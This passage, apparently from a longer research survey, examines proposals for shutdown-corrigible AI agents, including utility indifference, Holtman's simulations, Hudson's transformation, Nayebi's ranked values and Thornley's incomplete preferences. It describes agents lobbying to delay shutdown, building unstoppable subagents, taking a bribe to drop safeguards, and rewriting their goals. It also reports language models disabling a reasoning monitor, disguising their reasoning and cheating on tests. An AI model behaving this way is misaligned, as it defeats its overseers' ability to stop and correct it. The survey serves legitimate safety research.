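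In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) count a shutdown as complete only when the agent and all its subagents have stopped. Their proof that utility indifference leads to proper shutdown assumes that whatever the agent does first, it can still obey a shutdown instruction afterwards. An agent that can build unstoppable machinery violates this assumption.

*Causal indifference*, a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor, drops the minus sign. The agent picks the policy with the highest sum of two values, U_N in a world where nobody presses the button and U_S in a world where somebody does. The agent treats the press as set from outside, so it sees no benefit in trying to influence the press. In the example, obedient software scores 100 + 0 = 100 and software that ignores the button scores 101 − 1,000 = −899, so the agent writes the stop function. The proof now requires only that some obedient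 policy exists.

Causal indifference still gives the agent no reason to keep its operators properly informed, and Carey and Everitt conclude that no algorithm has yet met all the criteria in *Corrigibility*. The formal model also has a variable that records whether every subagent has stopped, but in practice a designer would need a U_S that detects this.

### Moving the reward function into the world

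Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, offers a different diagnosis. He argues that the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour in the 2015 analysis is partly due to placing the reward function outside the modelled world, where nothing can change it. He calls such a reward function "Platonic". An agent with a Platonic reward function has no reason to protect it.

In his model, a state of the world consists of the agent's current reward function and everything else. The agent's actions can therefore change its reward function, and so can other processes in the world. The agent is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because it predicts what its modified self would do and judges the result by its present reward function. The model doesn't cover damage to the agent's planning procedure or discount factor, because it treats both as outside the world.

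Holtman also defines the action set A to contain every sequence of commands that the agent could send to any actuator or subagent that might ever exist. If a command is for a device that doesn't exist yet, nothing responds to it, but the same command can have a new effect once the agent has built something that does respond. So although A never changes, it is not a fixed action set in the sense of the earlier theorems.

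### The car factory

Holtman tested his design in a simulated factory where the agent can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric cars in each step. People gradually turn against petrol cars and press a "stop petrol car production" button at the end of step 6. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 under the normal reward function, R_N, and −2 under R_S, the reward function used after the press. An electric car always earns 1. The agent can also build 9 petrol cars instead of 10 and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. It plans with perfect knowledge of how its world works.

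Without a correction term, the agent lobbied to postpone the press whenever it had any lobbying power. In one set of simulations, raising the post-press reward for an electric car to exactly 2 removed this incentive. With a reward of 1.5, the agent still lobbied for delay, and with 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. A designer would need to find this value in advance, so Holtman has the agent calculate a correction when the press happens.

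Let V(r; r′, x) be the discounted total that an agent with reward function r′ would collect from situation x onwards, as measured by r. In the step when people press the button, the agent receives this once, on top of its ordinary reward:

f_c(x) = V(R_N; R_N, x) − V(R_S; R_S, x)

With this term, the agent never lobbied. It built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the press and switched to electric cars, even when a single lobbying action could have moved the press by five steps.

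The formula starts from the situation just after the button press, which also reduces the problem with the coin. Holtman simulated a gamble that produces 20 cars or none, in which the agent can build a free arm that presses the button if the agent loses. With a correction based on the 2015 formula, the agent gambled even at a 30% chance of winning, but with f_c it gambled only when the chance was at least 50%. It was indifferent to the arm, so it still built one when the odds were good.

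f_c does not compensate the agent for everything connected with the button. If disabling the button also raised car production by 1%, the agent disabled it, and if doing so lowered production by 1%, the agent left it alone. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) had described a similar weakness in a simple form of indifference. If the compensation equals what the agent expects once it has reached the button, it may still gain by avoiding the button or by turning itself into an agent without one. Holtman's answer is to make tampering expensive. For example, the agent could keep its normal goal only while it receives signed messages from a secure operations centre, so that people press the button by stopping the messages.

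### Why it protects its goal but not its off-switch

In another set of simulations, the agent could rewrite part of its reward function in step 3 without losing any production. It would raise the normal reward for an electric car from 1 to 1.5, since the reward for petrol cars would still be higher and its behaviour wouldn't change, but it would not raise it to 2 or more. It also would not change the reward for a petrol car after the press from −2 to 1 or more. Holtman calls a new reward function *materially different* if it leads the successor to take actions that no longer maximise the original function, and the agent avoided creating successors with such functions.

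Holtman then let the agent build a second production line that makes only petrol cars and has its own controller, a subagent. One type of controller obeys a stop signal from the main agent, and the other ignores it. The two types cost the same, and the agent with f_c was indifferent between them.

A made-up example with Holtman's rewards shows why the two results differ. Suppose people press the button when three steps remain. Suppose also that each line makes 10 cars per step, an obedient line stops at once, and there is no discounting.

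| What the agent did before the press | Reward after the press, by the original R_S | Correction f_c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 30 | 60 − 30 = 30 | 60 |
| Rewrote R_S so that petrol cars earn 2 | −60 | 60 − 30 = 30 | −30 |
| Built a second line that obeys | 30 | 120 − 30 = 90 | 120 |
| Built a second line that ignores the signal | 30 − 60 = −30 | 120 + 30 = 150 | 120 |

If the agent rewrote R_S, it would go on making petrol cars and earn −60 by the original function. The correction would still subtract 30, because it is based on what an agent with the *original* R_S would earn. The correction therefore wouldn't offset the loss, so the agent refuses the rewrite.

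With the unstoppable line, even an agent with the original R_S would end up with 30 unwanted petrol cars. The subtracted value falls along with the real one, so the damage cancels out, as it did with the heavy machinery. Holtman's diagnosis therefore explains only half of the failure, because moving the reward function into the world gives the agent a reason to protect its goal but no reason to keep its machines stoppable.

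The agent without any correction, which lobbies against the button, did build the obedient line, because this avoided the loss of 60 after the expected press. As a compromise, Holtman applied only 90% of the correction. In the example, the obedient line is then worth 30 + 81 = 111 after a press and the unstoppable one is worth −30 + 135 = 105, so the agent builds the obedient one. But 111 is less than the 120 it would earn without a press, so it again has a reason to lobby. In Holtman's simulation, this agent both built the obedient line and lobbied.

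### A bribe of six cars

The incentive to protect the reward function is also limited. In one simulation, a creature that Holtman calls the Bribal Cat appeared just before step 3 and offered the agent free petrol cars if it deleted its correction term. The agent refused 4 cars but accepted 6. Its successor then lobbied to postpone the stop button press.

A few free cars are enough to offset the loss from a successor that lobbies, because the agent doesn't care when the press comes. By the agent's own measure, the only loss is one car in each step the successor spends lobbying, when it makes 9 instead of 10.

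Holtman made the agent harder to bribe by adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function. The agent then refused such a change for 5,004 cars but accepted it for 5,006. With a very large penalty, however, the agent may devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from remote dangers such as meteorites. Someone could also extort cars from it by threatening to alter its reward function, even if the threat were barely credible.

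No design can rule out every such failure. Holtman also imagines an Unstoppable Weasel that chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its reward function no matter what the agent does. He concludes that a proof of corrigibility has to assume some limits on what the world can contain.

### A minimum for life after the press

To make the agent take into account what it can do after a press, Holtman added a term, g_c, to the normal reward R_N. It subtracts 10,000 in any step when V(R_S; R_S, x) is below a threshold, which he set at 5. To avoid this penalty, the agent must keep things in a state from which an agent with R_S could earn at least 5.

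Holtman introduced g_c for a slightly different problem. In that simulation, a process would destroy the factory's ability to make electric cars at step 10, and the agent could prevent this at step 3 by giving up one car. The agent with f_c alone did not do so, and it produced nothing after the process had finished. When g_c was added, the agent gave up the car. Holtman made it a sixth requirement that an agent maintain whatever it needs to carry out its shutdown behaviour.

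The term also determines which production line the agent builds. In the table, an agent with R_S could earn 30 with the obedient line and −30 with the unstoppable one, so only the unstoppable line incurs the penalty. The agent with both f_c and g_c built the obedient line and didn't lobby. Because g_c is part of the normal reward, it has the same effect whenever the press comes and gives the agent no reason to change when that happens.

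But g_c only sets a minimum. Suppose a smaller line makes 4 petrol cars per step and nobody can stop it. After a press, an agent with R_S could earn 10 per step from electric cars and would lose 8 to the small line, a net gain of 2. At Holtman's discount factor of 0.9, in a factory that runs forever, this gain is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. That is well above the threshold, so g_c wouldn't penalise the small line, and the agent would again have no reason to choose a line with a stop function.

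The gap is bigger if the subagent doesn't make cars at all. Suppose it runs a line that produces only petrol engines. R_S counts finished cars, so it assigns no negative reward to engines. None of the agents Holtman simulated, with or without f_c and g_c, would have any reason to give this subagent a stop function, so it could keep making engines indefinitely after people had decided to end petrol car production.

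### What the proof assumes

Holtman's proof covers the agent with both terms. It relies on three constraints:

- **C1.** In every situation, the agent chooses an action that is certain to leave its reward function exactly as it is. The same must hold for an agent that has only R_N, with g_c included, and for one that has only R_S.
- **C2.** The rewards don't depend on which of these three reward functions is installed in the agent.
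- **C3.** The rest of the world doesn't respond to which of them is installed, so a given action has the same effects in all three cases.

Given these constraints, he proves that the agent acts exactly like an R_S agent after a press, because its later actions can't change the correction it receives at the press. He also proves that it acts exactly like an R_N agent before a press, because the correction makes the total after a press equal to what an R_N agent would have earned without one. This is why the first row of the table ends in 60.

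C1 assumes much of what a designer worried about self-modification would want to prove. To make C1 more plausible, Holtman has the agent break ties in favour of leaving its reward function alone, as Hibbard's agent did. This rule doesn't help when the Bribal Cat offers 6 cars, because the options are no longer tied. C1 is then false, and the proof doesn't apply. A similar tie-breaking rule for subagents would fail as soon as a stop function meant one fewer car.

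Holtman discovered that C3 mattered when he couldn't complete the proof without it. If C3 is false, the agent can build a device that checks whether R_S alone is installed and, if so, slows electric car production. The device activates only in the imagined future that the correction term subtracts, because the real agent keeps its full reward function after the press and just behaves like an R_S agent. In the three-step example, halving electric production in that imagined future lowers the subtracted value from 30 to 15, which raises the correction from 30 to 45 and the total from 60 to 75. The agent in Holtman's simulations built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the gain sooner.

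He solved this with an improved correction term that leaves the full reward function installed in both imagined futures, so the device has nothing to detect. The new proof needs only a version of C1. This is an improvement, but the problem came from another machine that the agent could build to exploit the minus sign, and the proof doesn't rule out every other machine that might continue after a press.

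### The fourth requirement remains unproved

Holtman states that his agents satisfy all five original requirements, but the strength of his evidence varies. He proves the first and fifth. The second and third depend on engineering measures that discourage tampering with the button. The fourth covers both successors and subagents, and his evidence for each is very different.

For successors, he proves that the agent would rather leave R_S intact than materially change it, if the two actions are otherwise equivalent and there is some chance of a press. The proof also assumes that the changed successor would itself meet constraints like C1 to C3. For subagents, he relies on the simulation of the second production line and on an expectation that advanced agents will prefer subagents they can stop and redirect, because in an unpredictable world they can't be sure which subgoals they will have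 later. He says he assumes this incentive will be enough to meet the fourth requirement, and that further safeguards would be welcome.

The expectation is reasonable for many ordinary projects, but his own results weaken it. The corrected agent ignores the coming press when it decides what to build. In one simulation, it spent step 6 upgrading its petrol car production, although the press came at the end of that step and the upgrade was never used. The agent therefore has reason to keep control of a subagent only if it is uncertain about the subagent's normal work. If it is sure that it will need engines for as long as it makes petrol cars, it has no such uncertainty about the engine line and will leave out a stop function if adding one has any downside.

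An agent that can stop a subagent may also have no reason to do so. After the press, the main agent follows R_S, which doesn't count engines. Even if the engine line had a stop function, the agent would have no reason to use it unless the line took up something it needed for electric cars. Other parts of an agent's goal can discourage it from keeping control of its subagents. Armstrong's attack on AUP, for example, depends on an agent that gains by building a subagent it can't command.

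Among other safeguards, Holtman suggests that society could make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without, so that an agent buying parts would choose stoppable ones. Designers could also penalise any subagent that the agent created and that nobody can stop. They would then need definitions of "created by the agent" and "stopped" with almost no loopholes, the same difficulty that Armstrong's boulder example raised for impact penalties. In Holtman's example, the agent founds and subsidises a hobby club where people build engines for its cars. Once someone presses the stop button, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money. Holtman thinks property rights might help to define what the agent should stop.

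He also proposes replacing full shutdown with a goal that makes the agent quickly accept a new reward function, R_N, from authorised people. If a subagent turned out to be harmful, those people could refer to it directly in the new R_N and specify how to end its activities, so they wouldn't have to define safe shutdown for every possible subagent in advance. But they would need to know that the subagent existed, and the main agent would need some way of stopping it.

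## Can corrigibility be passed on to every agent that an agent creates?

Corrigibility is *recursive* if it also holds for every agent that the agent creates, every agent those create, and so on. Holtman could support this property only with a simulation and an expectation about advanced agents, but two later papers offer theorems about it. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) converts almost any goal into a corrigible one and then extends the method to created agents. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent five goals in a strict order of priority. Both models start from a given list of actions, some of which create other agents.

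### Scoring each action as if the agent refused updates

Hudson posted a first version of the method in October 2025 and a revised one in August 2026. People use designated channels to request *updates*, which are changes to the agent's goal, including shutdown. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same if it were certain to keep that goal through every such request. An agent with a corrigible goal therefore has no reason to change its plans in anticipation of requests.

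Let G be the original goal, with its own reward and discount factor. The transformation works as follows:

1. Every action now includes a choice between refusing and accepting any update that arrives while the agent carries it out. Refusing costs nothing. Write a₀ for action a with refusal and a₁ for the same action with acceptance.
2. The agent predicts how much G would earn if it took action a, refused updates, and went on pursuing G. Call this Q_G(s, a₀).
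3. The agent receives Q_G(s, a₀) as its reward for action a, whether or not it actually refuses. If it accepts, it also receives a small bonus, δ.
4. The new discount factor is 0, so the agent cares only about the reward for its present action.
5. The agent receives the reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out.

The new reward is therefore

R_C(s, a₀) = Q_G(s, a₀)

R_C(s, a₁) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ

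Step 4 alone would not make the agent corrigible. The prediction in step 2 extends far into the future, so if the agent had no way to refuse an update, blocking it would earn a high reward immediately. Once the agent can refuse updates at no loss to itself, any way of blocking them that involves a loss is wasteful. The bonus then gives the agent a reason not to refuse.

### Two routes to the target

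Hudson illustrates the method with a board like the shutdown test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where a button off the path disables the shutdown tile. Suppose reaching the target directly is worth 90, going to the button first lowers this to 84, and shutting down is worth 0. The tile triggers a shutdown request half the time, and δ is 1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
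|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 90 | 90 |
| Direct route, accept | ½ × 90 = 45 | 90 + 1 = 91 |
| Button first, refuse | 84 | 84 |
| Button first, accept | 84 | 84 + 1 = 85 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designers removed the option of refusing, the agent would press the button, because 84 is more than 45. After the transformation, the agent still goes straight to the target but accepts shutdown. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, even if no request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one.

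The result depends on the detour leaving the agent worse off. If pressing the button lost the agent nothing, both routes would be worth 91 and the agent might press it. If pressing it helped with the task, the agent would do so. Hudson therefore advises designers to make sure that disrupting the update system always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal is *basic*, meaning that it places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. The transformed goal also performs as well as the original until the first update request, assuming that the world responds only to what the agent does and not to which goal is installed in it. This assumption is much like Holtman's constraint C3. Hudson also shows that the agent lets people interrupt an action partway through, which matters if the action is dangerous.

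### Rewriting itself

Training may give an agent a slightly different goal from the intended one. For example, an agent that should value fruit might come to value the reward signal itself, and would then gain by editing whatever calculates the signal. According to Hudson's Theorem 4.1, the transformed goal gives the agent no incentive to change its goal to get a better score, and neither does a mislearned version that matches the intended reward as long as the agent keeps its present goal. This is because the agent already has its reward when the edit takes effect, and it doesn't care about later rewards.

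The theorem assumes that the mislearned goal still has a discount factor of 0. If the agent gave any weight to future reward, editing the signal now could increase its reward later. Hudson argues that it is reasonable to expect short-sightedness from training by default, because long-term goals would need some training signal to produce them, but does not claim this is certain.

Even with this assumption, the theorem only removes one reason for the agent to rewrite itself and doesn't give it a reason to stay corrigible. Suppose the agent can replace its transformed goal with the original G. Step 2 scores the future as if the agent will pursue G either way, so the replacement doesn't itself change the score. But if it also saves a little time, the score rises, and the agent makes the replacement. From then on, the agent refuses updates. This doesn't count as tampering under Hudson's definition,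 because the agent gains from the saved time and not from the new goal. But a self-modified agent is its own successor, so the recursive version of the method can address this case.

### Extending the veto to created agents

The worker-agent example shows why the basic transformation isn't enough. The agent has ten days, with a stop request at the end of day 2. Suppose it can build a machine only on day 1, instead of working that day. The machine makes 1 unit a day starting on day 2, the same daily output as the agent. The agent can include a stop function, which lowers the machine's total output by 1 unit.

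Under the basic transformation, the agent scores each option as if it will refuse the request and work through day 10. It can't refuse on behalf of the machine, so it expects a stoppable machine to stop after day 2. An unstoppable machine adds 9 units, while a stoppable one adds nothing after the agent subtracts one unit for the stop function, so the agent builds the unstoppable one. When the request comes, the agent obeys it, but the machine keeps going.

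Hudson makes two changes. The agent can now also refuse updates to every agent descended from it, and it incurs a penalty, δ_P, for any action that creates an agent whose goal isn't recursively corrigible. A_NRC is the set of all such actions. The penalty must be larger than the whole range of Q_G, the difference between its highest and lowest values, so that nothing the agent could gain under G would make up for it. With a penalty of 20, the three options have these scores:

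| Action on day 1 | Veto covers only the agent | Veto also covers the machine | With the penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Build a stoppable machine | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Build an unstoppable machine | 18 | 18 | −2 |

The table leaves out the bonus for accepting updates, which is the same for all three options. The agent now builds the stoppable machine, and both stop when the request comes. Without the wider veto, the penalty would still deter the agent from building the unstoppable machine, but the agent would work alone rather than build the stoppable one, because 10 is more than 9.

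Theorem 3.6 states that this construction produces a recursively corrigible goal for every basic goal G. It also states that this goal performs as well as the penalised goal up to the first update request, again assuming that the world doesn't respond to which goal is installed. Hudson describes this as having no performance penalty, but the comparison is with the penalised goal, not with G. In the table, the agent gives up 1 unit by choosing 17 over 18, and the theorem doesn't count losses of this kind, however large.

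The proof takes only a few lines. The basic theorem shows that the agent itself is corrigible, and the penalty ensures that it never chooses an action in A_NRC. This relies on the actions already being sorted correctly. Hudson assumes that A_NRC is known and leaves a full definition of which actions create agents outside the paper's scope. As a short-term approximation, Hudson suggests counting actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would miss an agent that starts an existing network with new instructions or writes an ordinary program.

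### What the experiments tested

Hudson ran two experiments on gridworlds and one on language models. In the first gridworld, the agent had to cross two tiles. Each tile triggered shutdown 90% of the time unless the agent had pressed the matching button. Only one tile was a designated channel, and the agent was meant to accept shutdown from that tile and disable the other. With both tiles active, agents trained on the transformed goal accepted shutdown through the designated channel in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the maximum of 90%. None of the other training methods reached 10%. Agents that couldn't refuse shutdown pressed the button for the designated tile in 62.5% of runs.

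Hudson wants the agent to ignore changes from unauthorised people, so an agent that disables the undesignated tile is behaving as intended. But if operators found the official channel broken and tried to unplug the agent, they would also be using an undesignated channel, and the agent might stop them too.

In the second gridworld, the agent picked ripe and unripe fruit. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. Agents with the transformed goal accepted an update in 95% to 98% of runs, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5% for standard agents. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervision. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked 0.33 fruits per run under supervision, compared with 7.82 for standard agents. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a forum post on the same method,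 describes the gridworld evidence as preliminary.

The third experiment used three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each received 64 programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, along with an instruction to cheat. According to the prompt, a monitor would read the model's reasoning and stop its code from running if it detected an intention to cheat. The model could turn the monitor off by writing one line to a settings file.

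| Average over the three models | Ordinary goal | Goal with the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Turned off the monitor | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise its reasoning | 17.3% | 0.1% |
| Cheated on the tests | 87.0% | 92.2% |

The drop from 73.4% to 1.0% is much weaker evidence than it looks. The models didn't calculate any action values or receive any rewards. The prompt for the transformed goal included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the result mostly shows that the models followed an instruction. Hudson didn't test a plain instruction to leave the monitor on, which would have shown whether the rest of the prompt added anything. The transformed goal also left out the ordinary goal's instruction to avoid getting caught by the monitor, which could explain why the models stopped disguising their reasoning.

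Agents cannot create other agents in any of the three experiments, including the extra tests in the appendices, so the evidence for the recursive version is entirely theoretical.

### Five ranked components

Nayebi's approach uses a game between an assistant and a human, and doesn't require a short-sighted goal or a power to refuse. In each round, the assistant can propose an action and wait for approval, act without approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either approves the action or switches the assistant off. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five components. The weights in this table are made up, and task usefulness ranges from −1 to 1.

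| Component | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 8 | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
| Access to the off-switch | 5 | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as after inaction, otherwise down to −1 |
| Truthfulness | 4 | 1 if all its statements are true, otherwise −1 |
| Low impact | 3 | 0 if a set of auxiliary measures stays the same as after inaction, otherwise down to −1 |
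| Task usefulness | 1 | −1 to 1 |

The weights are spaced so that success at the task can't compensate for a safety violation. The assistant scores at least 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0 if it waits, since waiting leaves the switch alone, and at most −8 + 4 + 1 = −3 if it acts without approval, so it always waits. Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, and minimizes its impact. Within those limits, it pursues the task.

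This avoids the cancellation that made utility indifference fail, because no correction term offsets a low safety score. The assistant must also wait for human approval before creating each new agent, which is a safeguard if the human understands what the proposed agent will do.

### What the theorem assumes about spawned agents

Theorem 3 extends the result to several rounds and to agents that create other agents. The action set can now contain "spawn", which starts a new process from given source code, network weights or a prompt. The state of the world includes a list of all running subagents. Nayebi's definition of corrigibility over several rounds requires every spawned agent to be corrigible too.

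The theorem meets this requirement because Nayebi defines "spawn" so that the new agent inherits the five components from its maker. The assistant never has a choice between a corrigible subagent and an incorrigible one, so the theorem doesn't show which it would prefer.

The theorem bounds the probability that the assistant fails, meaning that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies, or has an avoidable impact. This definition doesn't cover the behaviour of spawned agents. A new agent that inherits the five components may still learn them inaccurately or plan badly, so each agent needs its own bound. If 50 agents each have a failure probability of up to 1%, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 50%.

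Two other features of the model exclude the difficult case. When either player selects "off", the whole game enters a permanent shutdown state, so a subagent can't keep working after its maker has stopped. The inheritance rule also applies only to "spawn", but Nayebi gives "write" as an example of an ordinary action. An assistant that can write files might write a program for another process to run later, and the rule wouldn't cover that program. The human would have to notice the danger when approving the text.

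The low-impact component might not catch it either. In the published version, its baseline is one step of inaction, which is the kind Armstrong's subagent exploits. Once a subagent is running, its effects appear on both sides of the comparison. One suggested auxiliary measure checks that the assistant's own components and weights haven't changed, but not a subagent's.

### How errors grow over rounds

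Theorem 3 allows the assistant to learn its components imperfectly and to plan imperfectly. Let ε be the combined size of these errors over the whole game. For each kind of failure, the proof in Nayebi's first version bounds the probability in round t, counting from 0, by

ε / (γᵗ · (Δ − ε₀))

Here Δ is the margin by which the weights favour the safe choice in one round. The most that later rounds could favour the unsafe choice is ε₀ = 2B · γ/(1 − γ), where B is the largest possible reward in a round. The bound grows by a factor of 1/γ every round because the assistant discounts later losses, as the self-modifying agents of Tětek and colleagues did.

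A higher γ would slow this growth, but the theorem also requires every margin to exceed ε₀. The low-impact margin can be no larger than that component's weight, which is 3 in the table. The three components above it have larger weights, so B is more than four times the low-impact weight. The condition can then hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below one ninth. Nayebi notes that for γ below one half, a designer can satisfy the condition for the deference margin by raising the weight on deference. But this also raises B, which makes the low-impact condition harder to meet. For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards.

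An assistant with γ below one ninth is almost as short-sighted as Hudson's. At γ = 0.05, which some choices of weights allow, the bound grows twentyfold per round. If the bound for the first round is one in a million, the total for the first five rounds is about 17%. The sixth round brings the total above 100%, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. These totals are upper limits, and a real assistant might do much better.

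The theorem's other two parts are weaker still. One concerns a gradual loss of control, which Nayebi measures from 0 to 1. Over ten rounds without a failure, its upper bound on the chance that this loss passes 0.5 is about 98.8%. The other part guarantees a net benefit to humans only if every safe round has the highest possible task usefulness and the errors are zero.

### Who sorts the actions

Hudson and Nayebi both model the creation of agents, which is an advance on proofs that leave it out. But neither models how anyone tells a safe creation from an unsafe one. Hudson builds this judgement into the set A_NRC, and Nayebi into the definition of "spawn".

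Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that idles while the program runs and misbehaves if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict the misbehaviour could also tell whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Nayebi offers the result as a warning about agents whose values an attacker has overwritten, but it applies equally to a designer who wants to decide whether arbitrary programs belong in A_NRC. Nayebi also shows that checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, although an agent that first misbehaves one step later would pass.

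A designer can avoid the impossibility by penalising the creation of any agent that nobody has certified as safe. This strict rule also excludes many harmless and useful programs, a loss that isn't counted in Theorem 3.6 because the theorem uses the penalised goal as its standard. The rule is also hard to apply when the agent's actions are single keystrokes, because almost any keystroke could be part of an unsafe program. If the designer put every keystroke in A_NRC, the agent would incur the same penalty whatever it did, so the penalty would no longer affect its choice. If A_NRC contained only the command that runs the program, the agent could write the program and leave it for someone else to run.

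Soares and colleagues had objected to penalising agents for building successors without shutdown buttons, because the agent would keep looking for designs that the penalty didn't cover. Hudson's wider veto partly answers this objection. When the worker-agent could refuse updates only for itself, an unstoppable machine was worth 9 units more than a stoppable one. With the veto extended to the machine, the difference is only the 1 unit lost by including the stop function, so the agent has much less reason to search for gaps in A_NRC. But 1 unit was enough to make the agent leave out the stop function in the 2015 heavy machinery example, and it would be enough here too if the designer had missed that action.

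## Would an agent with incomplete preferences rewrite them?

Utility indifference and the corrigibility transformation both change the reward an agent gets around a shutdown. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, instead proposes giving the agent no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late, so that it has no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown. Its preferences would then be *incomplete*, meaning that some pairs of outcomes have no ranking, not even a tie. Critics have objected that an agent with such preferences would gain by rewriting them.

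### A gap that a better offer doesn't close

A *history* is everything that happens to the agent until its shutdown. Thornley wants training to produce *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. Under POST, the agent prefers some histories to others of the same length, but never prefers a history to one of a different length. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when offered both, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

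Suppose the worker-agent could have one of three histories: stopping after two days with 2 units made, or running for ten days with either 9 or 10 units made. Under POST, it always picks 10 units over 9, but picks at random between the two-day history and either ten-day history. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign the two-day history the same utility as both ten-day histories, which would make 9 units as good as 10.

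An agent that was merely indifferent between the two-day history and the 9-unit one would always pick 10 units over the two-day history. Thornley gives up complete preferences because indifference is this fragile. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out a theorem he proved about agents that can influence a shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects without a press will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause it. An agent with complete preferences avoids doing either only if it is exactly indifferent between the two, and any small change in its prospects breaks the tie.

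### From histories to gambles

An agent that picked at random between lifespans might resist shutdown half the time. Thornley answers that outside simple test environments, no action fixes the agent's lifespan. Resistance can fail, and an agent that complies may be left running. Every option is therefore a gamble over the same possible lengths, with different probabilities. For such gambles he derives a condition called *neutrality*:

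If X is at least as good as Y given each possible length, and better given at least one, the agent always picks X.

The derivation also assumes that an agent without a preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) gave language models choices of this kind. In one, the model is drafting a mayor's speech and can spend effort to change the odds of an early shutdown.

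| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Change the odds | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score changes the odds, but a neutral agent does not, because 4 is more than 3 and 9 is more than 8.

Neutrality doesn't determine the agent's choice when one option is better given a short life and the other is better given a long one. In these cases, Thornley has the agent add up its expected utilities given each length, without weighting them by how likely each length is. The agent then acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown comes. It can still make long-term investments, and unlike an agent under utility indifference, it plans for a possible early shutdown.

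### The pizza contract

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that incomplete preferences tend to become complete. In their example, John and David share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others, because one of them would veto each swap.

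An example with invented probabilities illustrates what they lose this way. The pair starts with mushroom 25% of the time and anchovy 75% of the time, and receives one offer. If they hold mushroom, the offer is anchovy, and if they hold anchovy, it is pepperoni. Without a contract, they refuse either offer.

| Rule | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
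| No contract | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Accept both swaps | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Accept anchovy always, pepperoni with probability ⅓ | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.50 |

David would reject a contract to accept both swaps, since he would lose 0.25. The randomised contract keeps the chance of anchovy at 75% and shifts all of mushroom's probability to pepperoni, so both parties gain 0.25.

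In the original model, the only actions are accepting and refusing a swap. The argument adds a third action, committing in advance to a rule for later swaps. If John and David are two parts of a single agent, signing the contract is self-modification. Wentworth and Lorell claim that the same trick works whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. They conclude that designers can't use incomplete preferences for safety without finding a way around the argument.

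They present it as an intuitive sketch and note that, oddly, the pair ignores the future when it considers a swap but plans ahead when it signs the contract. They suggest that the sketch could still describe a system whose designer or training process adjusts its preferences beforehand.

### Lifespans instead of toppings

Of the worker-agent's three histories, 9 units over ten days corresponds to the mushroom, 10 units over ten days to the pepperoni, and the two-day history to the anchovy. With the same chances, the contract leaves the probability of a two-day life at 75% and raises output from 9 units to 10 in the other 25% of cases. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to sign, since it makes one more unit given a long life and nothing changes given a short one. So the objection applies to lifespans too. The result is worrying even though the overall chance of a short life stays the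 same, because one time in three the contract produces an agent that always takes the good long life over the short one.

Thornley's agent picks at random when it lacks a preference, whereas the pizza pair keeps what it has. Picking at random doesn't remove the incentive. An agent that accepted each swap half the time would average 9.75 units given a long life, and it could raise this to 10 by binding itself to always give up the 9-unit history.

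Thornley offers a general reply to the worry that such agents will complete their preferences. Usually the threat is that a series of trades could take the agent from 10 units to the two-day history and then to 9 units, leaving it worse off than when it started. The agent can avoid this without changing its preferences by making a plan and sticking to it. This reply works against such losses. But safety depends on how the agent behaves, and an agent could also get the contract's gains by sticking to a plan. It would then take the long life over the short one just as often as if it had rewritten its preferences.

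His account of gambles gives a better answer. If every option leaves every length possible, a neutral agent that adds up its utilities across lengths can rank all the options it will ever face, so its preferences have no gaps for a contract to fill. The missing preferences matter during training, when they lead the agent to learn to ignore the probabilities of different lengths. But ignoring those probabilities gives the agent another reason to bind itself.

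### A robot built before the news

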